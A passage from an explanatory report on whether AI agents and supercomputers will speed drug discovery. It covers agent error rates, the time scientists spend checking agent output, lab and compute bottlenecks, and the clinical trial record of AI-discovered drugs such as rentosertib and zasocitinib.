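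MAGI's molecules met the main goal in six of the nine projects, including the one on factor Xa, the target of the clot pill. MAGI's success depended mainly on whether the models that scored the molecules were accurate for the kind of chemistry in each project. In one GSK project, the team wanted a solubility outside the range in the model's training data. MAGI switched to a related measure of solubility, which improved its proposals, but they still missed the original goal.

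The six successes are also less certain than laboratory results, because the same kinds of model that guided the agent also scored its molecules. *From Benchmark to Bench* didn't include a run with fixed goals, so the benefit of letting the agent revise them is unknown. In a separate blind test, four chemists couldn't tell MAGI's molecules from compounds the companies had made. That suggests the agent's designs were realistic, but also that chemists may struggle to spot a bad one by eye.

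### Small errors add up

Lorton's main worry about long workflows is that errors compound when programs don't work well together. The simplest version of the problem is

chance that every step is right = (chance that one step is right)^(number of steps)

| Chance that each step is right | After 8 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 12% |
| 95% | 66% | 36% |
| 99% | 92% | 82% |

The formula assumes that errors are unrelated and that the agent never corrects one. Agents can do better by checking each step. If they catch and fix four in five errors, the success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, and the chance of completing eight steps correctly rises from 66% to 92%.

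Checks work well for visible mistakes, such as a file that won't open or a molecule with impossible bonds, but badly for wrong answers that look right. For example, a binding model may give an unfamiliar molecule an unjustifiably high score. The agent can't discover that error by running the same model again, so it needs a different kind of model or a laboratory measurement.

### Invented findings and old data

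Language models can also cite papers that don't exist or draw conclusions that their sources don't support. BMS can reduce this risk by requiring agents to link every claim to a source and save every program setting, so that another scientist can repeat the analysis. MAGI already saves each version of its goals. Scientists can use such records to catch invented evidence, but an analysis they can repeat can still give a wrong prediction.

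An agent can make less obvious errors when it combines old company data from different tests. Suppose a BMS laboratory found that 3 units of an anticlotting drug blocked half the protein in a test on purified factor Xa. Another laboratory tested a similar drug in blood plasma and needed 60 units for the same effect. An agent that combined the two numbers would rate the second drug as 20 times weaker, even if the difference came entirely from the tests.

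Supporters reply that agents can help repair such records. An agent could read the original laboratory notes, label each result with the method used and flag measurements that don't belong together. BigHat's experience gives this some support, because Claude and the researchers went back to the raw data halfway through the project and changed the measures and the test plan. But an agent can't recover a detail that nobody wrote down, so BMS would have to repeat the most important measurements.

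### The time people spend checking

An agent saves a scientist time only if checking its work is quicker than doing the work. On average,

hours saved = hours to do it by hand − hours to check − (share of answers that fail × hours to redo)

Suppose a scientist takes 20 hours to write a target report by hand and 4 hours to check one written by an agent. If 40% of the agent's reports are unusable, close to the best agent's failure rate on *TxBench-PP*, and the scientist has to redo those by hand, the agent saves an average of 20 − 4 − (0.4 × 20), or 8 hours per report. If checking takes 12 hours, the agent saves no time. Both estimates assume the scientist catches every bad report.

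Checking documents suits AI agents because a person can compare each statement they make with a written record. The drug company Enveda tested Claude on 1,061 pages of manufacturing records. Claude flagged all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and 7 that they had missed, and the time people spent on the review fell from more than 25 hours to less than 3. Judging a new drug target takes longer because a scientist has to decide whether the biology makes sense as well as whether the quotations are accurate.

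Lorton expects many chemists to turn off Bunsen's ability to start calculations by itself. Bunsen will then propose which programs to run, in what order and with what settings, and wait for approval. This catches mistakes before they use up GPU time, but gives each chemist more decisions to make. Lorton also says there are too few experts in these calculations, and that Bunsen can help them by filling in the details of a plan they describe in plain English. Schrödinger assigns up to five computational chemists to each of its own drug programmes, while some of its customers assign a quarter or half of one person's time to a programme.

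### Computing power, tools, data or laboratories?

Kelleher's claim that more computing means more work holds only while computing is the slowest part. Computing was a constraint in Claude's binder test, where Anthropic allowed up to $10,000 of it per target, or about 2,500 hours on an H100 GPU, according to its *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026). BMS's 576 Rubin GPUs could repeat the search for all 15 targets in less than three days, even if they were no faster than H100s.

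Better software can have the same effect as more hardware. In just under four weeks, an Anthropic research model sped up more than 30 biology models about fourfold on average. If the whole binder search sped up by that much, BMS's machine could finish it in about 16 hours. The company should therefore improve its most heavily used programs before deciding it needs more GPUs.

Toolkits have also made it easier for agents to operate scientific programs. The MAGI results suggest that, for small molecules, the accuracy of those programs now matters more than the agent's skill in coordinating them. Making the programs more accurate will require measuring new kinds of molecules. According to *El Agente Fármaco* (2026), it is an open question whether BMS also needs a language model trained specifically for drug research, because general models already combine knowledge from many fields.

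Laboratory testing is the other constraint. BigHat tested about 100 variants a week, even with an automated laboratory. At that rate, it would take almost seven years to test the 35,000 antibodies that Claude designed for Divergence in a month. Some screens can test thousands of antibodies in one mixture, but the best candidates still need separate tests of stability, safety and effect on cells. *El Agente Fármaco* proposes connecting agents to robots that make and test molecules. ChemAgents, a chemistry system covered in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, has already used robots for seven set tasks, one of them in a new laboratory.

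Davis describes BMS's existing machine as saturated, so the company is short of computing power now. If the new system removes that shortage in 2027, delays are more likely to come from making and testing the molecules. Adding agents would then add to the backlog of untested molecules unless BMS also expanded its laboratories or used the agents to choose fewer, more informative experiments.

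## Will faster discovery bring more medicines to patients?

Faster laboratory work can bring a drug to patients a year or two sooner, but it doesn't make the drug more likely to work. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, usually in Phase 2, which gives the first good sign of whether a treatment helps. AI-discovered drugs seem to pass Phase 1 more often than other drugs, but too few have finished Phase 2 to tell whether AI helps there.

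### How much time the laboratory can save

Santoro says scientists have traditionally needed four to six years to get from a target to a molecule ready for its first safety tests. The review *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median of 8.3 years for the clinical development that follows. If the laboratory stage takes five years and the 8.3 years include regulatory review, the whole process takes 13.3 years.

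share of total time saved = cut in laboratory time × laboratory years ÷ total years

A 30% cut in laboratory time therefore saves 0.3 × 5 ÷ 13.3, or 11% of the total.

| Laboratory stage | Laboratory years | Total years | Share of total saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 5.0 | 13.3 | – |
| 30% shorter | 3.5 | 11.8 | 11% |
| 50% shorter | 2.5 | 10.8 | 19% |
| 18 months | 1.5 | 9.8 | 26% |
| No time at all | 0 | 8.3 | 38% |

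BMS says it has cut the time to make medicines for trials by 20% to 30%, and hopes to reach 50%. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine reports going from a target to a finished drug candidate in about 18 months.

Getting a drug a year or two sooner matters a great deal to someone with a fatal disease, but only if the drug works. Exscientia designed DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about 4.5 years, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). In January 2020 its partner, Sumitomo, announced that DSP-1181 had entered human trials, a first for an AI-designed drug. Sumitomo later dropped it because it didn't meet the expected criteria, MedCity News reports.

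### Why Phase 2 matters more than Phase 1

About 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25% to 30% from Phase 3, according to FDA figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Taking the middle of the last range,

chance of passing all three phases = 0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275 = 6.4%

That is close to the 7.9% of Phase 1 drugs that *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* says eventually win approval.

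The table shows what happens to 1,000 drugs if the success rate in either Phase 1 or Phase 2 rises by 17.5 percentage points. The costs are average costs for each phase from Sertkaya and colleagues, and they include trials of drugs that fail.

| Success rates | Start Phase 2 | Start Phase 3 | Pass Phase 3 | Trial cost per drug that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA figures | 700 | 231 | 64 | $668 million |
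| Phase 1 rises from 70% to 87.5% | 875 | 289 | 79 | $646 million |
| Phase 2 rises from 33% to 50.5% | 700 | 354 | 97 | $549 million |

The better Phase 1 rate produces 25% more successful drugs but lowers the cost of each by only 3%, because most of the extra drugs that pass Phase 1 fail in later, more expensive trials. The better Phase 2 rate produces 53% more successful drugs and lowers the cost of each by 18%.

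Phase 2 also has more room for improvement. If every drug passed Phase 1, 91 of the 1,000 would succeed, compared with about 190 if every drug that reached Phase 2 passed it. Raising the pass rate of either phase by the same proportion would produce the same number of successes, but at a lower cost if the gain came in Phase 2.

David Shaywitz and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion in an article for *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. They modelled equivalent improvements in speed, cost and success rates, and found that better results around Phase 2 had the greatest effect (Shaywitz, 2026, *AI in Drug R&D*). Much AI research still concentrates on finding molecules, where data are plentiful.

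Faster discovery could also produce more candidates without improving their chances of success. At the FDA's rates, ten extra drugs entering Phase 1 would yield an average of 0.64 successful drugs. Their trials would cost an average of $424 million in total, about ten times the $40 million assumed earlier for BMS's hardware. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) compares such candidates to sports cars queueing at a slow toll booth. Pearlman also reports that the biotechnology investor Bruce Booth expects an abundance of drugs to worsen the industry's productivity problems.

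BMS could avoid the queue by choosing better candidates from a larger early pool, without starting more trials. That fits Robert Plenge's statement in July that the aim was a higher chance of picking the right programme rather than speed for its own sake. If BMS succeeds, its Phase 2 success rate should rise.

### How AI-discovered drugs have fared

By 18 November 2026 the FDA had approved no AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The evidence therefore comes from drugs still in trials and drugs that companies have abandoned.

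Jayatunga and colleagues published the first widely cited count of success rates in 2024. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotechnology companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 drugs with Phase 1 results had succeeded (87.5%), as had 4 of the 10 with Phase 2 results (40%). *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives historical averages of 40% to 65% for Phase 1 and about 40% for Phase 2.

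*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives the usual interpretation, that the results suggest AI designs better molecules but doesn't choose better targets. The reasoning is that Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients.

The Phase 2 sample is too small to support the second half of that interpretation. By a standard statistical method, 4 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from 12% to 74%, so AI could have nearly doubled the usual rate or cut it by more than half. For Phase 1, the range is 68% to 97%, which barely includes the FDA's ordinary rate of 70%.

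Newer counts include more drugs but few additional results. IntuitionLabs reports that an analysis presented to the American Society of Clinical Oncology in 2026 found 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies in human trials. Sixty had completed Phase 1 and only eight had completed Phase 2. Completing a phase doesn't mean a drug passed it. The 2024 study counted ten drugs with Phase 2 results, so the two counts must use different rules. MedCity News reports that about 175 AI-originated programmes have entered trials, after roughly $60 billion of investment since 2019.

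Researchers would need Phase 2 results for about 60 drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 33% to 50%. If most of the 60 drugs that have completed Phase 1 go on to Phase 2, researchers could have nearly that many results within several years.

### What counts as AI-discovered?

"AI-discovered" has no official definition. Jayatunga and colleagues included drugs and vaccines that AI designed, older drugs for which AI found a new use, and drugs aimed at targets that AI found. IntuitionLabs includes any drug whose developer gives AI substantial credit for the target or the molecule, so its list depends partly on how companies describe their work.

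Such definitions can make Phase 1 results look better than they are. An older drug with a new use may already have passed safety tests in people. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* also cites Bender and colleagues' point that most AI programmes work with well-understood biology and chemistry, which are less likely to cause safety problems. Historical averages include many riskier drugs. A fairer test would compare each AI-discovered drug with a conventional one of the same type, for the same disease and with an equally familiar target.

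The 2024 study also left out large drugmakers' own projects, so a drug like BMS's sickle cell treatment wouldn't appear in it even if AI had been essential.

The estimated benefit of AI also depends on which historical average is used. Boston Consulting Group estimated that AI could roughly double a drug's chance of reaching the market, from 5–10% to 9–18%, according to Santoro. Nearly all of that gain comes from Phase 1. A Phase 1 success rate of 87.5% would multiply the overall chance by 2.2 if the historical average were 40%, but by only 1.25 if it were 70%.

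### Rentosertib: a new target and a new molecule

Insilico's rentosertib is the most advanced test of whether AI can choose a drug target. The company's software selected the protein TNIK, then designed a pill to block it and treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. One of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. Even with existing drugs, patients typically live for two to four years after diagnosis, according to PharmaVoice.

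In a Phase 2a trial, Insilico randomly assigned 71 patients in China to rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who got which. The main sign of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

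*Redefining drug discovery* reports that the improvement grew with the dose, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But Insilico divided the 71 patients among several groups, so a few unusual patients could have shifted a group's average considerably. The trial also wasn't designed to prove that the drug works, as MedCity News points out, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that lasts years.

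A larger trial should settle the question. Insilico gave the first Phase 3 patient a dose in September 2026 and plans to enrol about 320 people at 47 Chinese centres. Participants will take rentosertib or a placebo for a year. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

### Promising signals that faded

Recursion's REC-994 shows why longer trials matter. The company used AI to analyse images of cells and picked an existing molecule to treat cerebral cavernous malformation, a condition with clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain. In a Phase 2 trial, the lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on a placebo, according to IntuitionLabs. The drug also met its safety goal.

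Longer follow-up didn't show a lasting improvement, and Recursion dropped REC-994 and two other programmes in May 2025. A Recursion spokesperson called the decision "data-driven" and a planned result of the merger with Exscientia (Rogelberg, 2025, *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive*).

Recursion has a more promising result from REC-4881, a drug it licensed from Takeda after AI suggested a new use. The drug is for an inherited condition that causes hundreds or thousands of precancerous growths in the bowel. PharmaVoice reports that treated patients had a median 43% reduction in these growths after three months. That figure measures change over time, not a difference from placebo. The trial is due to finish in 2027.

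Verge Genomics had a clearer failure with VRG50635, which its AI platform identified as a possible treatment for ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. The drug missed its main efficacy goal in a Phase 1b trial. Verge had expected it to lower the blood level of neurofilament light chain, a protein that damaged nerve cells release, but the level rose, according to IntuitionLabs. But measuring the protein let Verge discover the problem before it paid for a large Phase 2 trial.

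BenevolentAI tested an eczema treatment on 91 adults for 28 days. The treatment was safe but missed its goals for reducing itch and inflammation. MedCity News concludes that the molecule worked as designed, but acting on its target didn't help patients. Sceptics expect this kind of failure from AI, although conventional drugs often fail in the same way.

### Zasocitinib: a better molecule for a known target

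Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib is closer to approval than any other drug described as a product of AI. The FDA expects to decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. Takeda also tested zasocitinib against Sotyktu, a BMS pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on Sotyktu (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*).

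The biotechnology company Nimbus discovered zasocitinib with Schrödinger, using physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and its research president, Peter Tummino, said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for it. The AI tools also didn't find the drug's target, TYK2. BMS confirmed that blocking TYK2 helps patients when it won approval for Sotyktu in 2022.

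Zasocitinib is therefore good evidence that computers can help chemists make a better medicine, but not that AI can choose targets. Stein Gold, who led the comparison with Sotyktu, attributes the difference to two properties of the zasocitinib molecule, its greater selectivity for TYK2 and its longer-lasting effect on an inflammatory signal. The result is also awkward for BMS, whose worldwide Sotyktu sales reached only $291 million in 2025.

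Moderna and Merck use AI differently, to choose which features of each patient's tumour a treatment should attack. They announced that their personalised treatment, given with Merck's cancer drug Keytruda, met its Phase 3 goals for preventing the cancer's return. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, note that this use of AI is more about decisions for individual patients than about developing new drugs.

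### Can AI get better at choosing targets?

Sceptics mainly argue that difficulty finding a molecule that binds to a target has seldom stopped a treatment from reaching patients. Shaywitz points out that public databases contain more than a million molecules with known biological activity, but companies sell only a few thousand drugs. AI can therefore add many more such molecules without leading to many more drugs. In an article, Shaywitz, Bender and others call AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited".

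Daphne Koller, the founder of the AI drug company insitro, thinks that AI has become good at designing molecules for a chosen biological mechanism, but that scientists often choose the wrong mechanism. Many companies also pursue the same familiar mechanisms. About a quarter of the drug-target pairs in the industry's 2024 pipeline involved 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. Over the previous decade, the pipeline nearly doubled, while the number of new targets entering it each year fell sharply.

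AI learns fastest from quick, reliable feedback. A program that writes software can run its code and return any errors within seconds, but trial results for a drug target chosen by AI may take years.

Koller still expects AI to transform medicine eventually. She wants companies to measure more human biology, especially how cells and tissues respond to changes, and use the results to model particular diseases. Companies can also start with human genetics. If people born with a less active version of a protein rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the protein may prevent it.

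Koller's review supports this approach, since drugs succeed substantially more often when there is strong evidence that their target drives the disease. Genetic evidence has limits, however, because a person with a protective variant has had it since birth, whereas a patient may start taking a drug after decades of damage.

Large drugmakers are paying for such research. In October 2026 AstraZeneca agreed to pay insitro $40 million upfront to look for targets in liver and heart disease, using human genetics, laboratory models and machine learning. It could pay up to $1.46 billion more if the work succeeds, according to pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development* (2026). AstraZeneca has therefore committed less than 3% of the possible total before seeing results. BMS and Lilly are also insitro partners.

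Few trials have tested AI's choice of targets. Only 24 of 6,147 drugs in clinical development, or 0.4%, involved a target that AI had discovered, according to 2024 figures that IntuitionLabs cites. A low Phase 2 success rate among AI-designed drugs for conventional targets would be weak evidence of how well AI can find new targets.

The two sides also disagree about how many Phase 2 failures better molecules could prevent. A drug can fail because its target doesn't matter to the disease, but Shaywitz acknowledges that it can also fail because too little of it reaches the right tissue or because the trial was badly designed.

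Suppose that 67 of every 100 drugs fail Phase 2, 13 because of the molecule and 54 because of the target. If AI prevented half of the molecule failures, the success rate would rise from 33% to about 40%. If it also prevented a quarter of the target failures, the rate would reach 53%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how better molecules could help somewhat in Phase 2 even if AI never found a better target.

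### Learning faster from patients

Supporters also argue that the new supercomputers help companies learn faster. LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026) describes the BMS and Lilly machines as a way to apply advanced models to private data across a whole company, but warns that better models don't automatically lead to better medicines.

A model needs results from patients to learn which targets work. BMS has more of these results than a young AI company, but old trials may not show why a drug failed. If nobody measured how much of the drug reached the diseased tissue, a model can't distinguish a bad target from a bad molecule.

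Early measurements can shorten the wait when they reliably predict a patient's later health, but few diseases have such a measurement. In the BMS sickle cell trial, fetal haemoglobin levels could give a useful signal long before the company knows how patients fare over several years.

Proving that an early measurement, or biomarker, predicts later health takes time and money. Shaywitz, who once worked on this problem at Merck, says that companies hesitate to stop a project because of a biomarker, and that regulators demand even more evidence before accepting one as the main result of a trial. Competitors can also use a proven biomarker without paying for the research. A drugmaker with a supercomputer therefore has little reason to do this research alone, and public funders or groups of companies may have to do some of it.

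### When the benefits could show

Investors disagree about how far AI will change trials. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners told Primack and Rychlewski that AI would fundamentally disrupt the industry once it had more data on cells and populations, faster regulation and, eventually, quantum computing. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital expects AI to handle easier tasks, such as statistics and documents for the FDA, but he expects the expensive work of recruiting patients at hundreds of sites to remain.

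Company forecasts have often been too early. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, first expected to have drugs in trials by the end of 2025, then later moved that to the end of 2026. Santoro expected the first real evidence on whether AI-designed drugs work by the end of 2026. Phase 3 results are available for zasocitinib but aren't due for rentosertib until 2029. Generate Biomedicines expects results in late 2028 or early 2029 from two Phase 3 trials of an asthma antibody it optimised with AI.

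Eli Lilly expects benefits from its supercomputer, LillyPod, around 2030. At the average pace in Sertkaya and colleagues' study, a molecule Lilly first made when LillyPod opened in February 2026 would enter Phase 2 in early 2030 and reach the market in late 2035. The benefits in 2030 would therefore mostly be promising candidates, unless the machine also helps drugs already in trials.

BMS is about a year behind Lilly. The table applies the same averages to a molecule that BMS first makes in January 2027. The last column assumes that BMS halves the length of the laboratory stage but that trials take as long as before.

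| Milestone | Average pace | Laboratory stage halved |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 starts | August 2029 | April 2028 |
| Phase 2 starts | December 2030 | September 2029 |
| Phase 3 starts, if the drug does well enough | April 2033 | December 2031 |
| FDA approval, if the drug works | October 2036 | June 2035 |

BMS will therefore have to wait until the early 2030s to learn whether drugs discovered with the new machine do better in Phase 2. One or two successes won't be enough to show this, because about a third of drugs pass Phase 2 anyway. A single company would need many years to collect the 60 or so results needed for a reliable answer. If drugmakers published how they used AI in each project, including the failures, researchers could combine their results and find out sooner.
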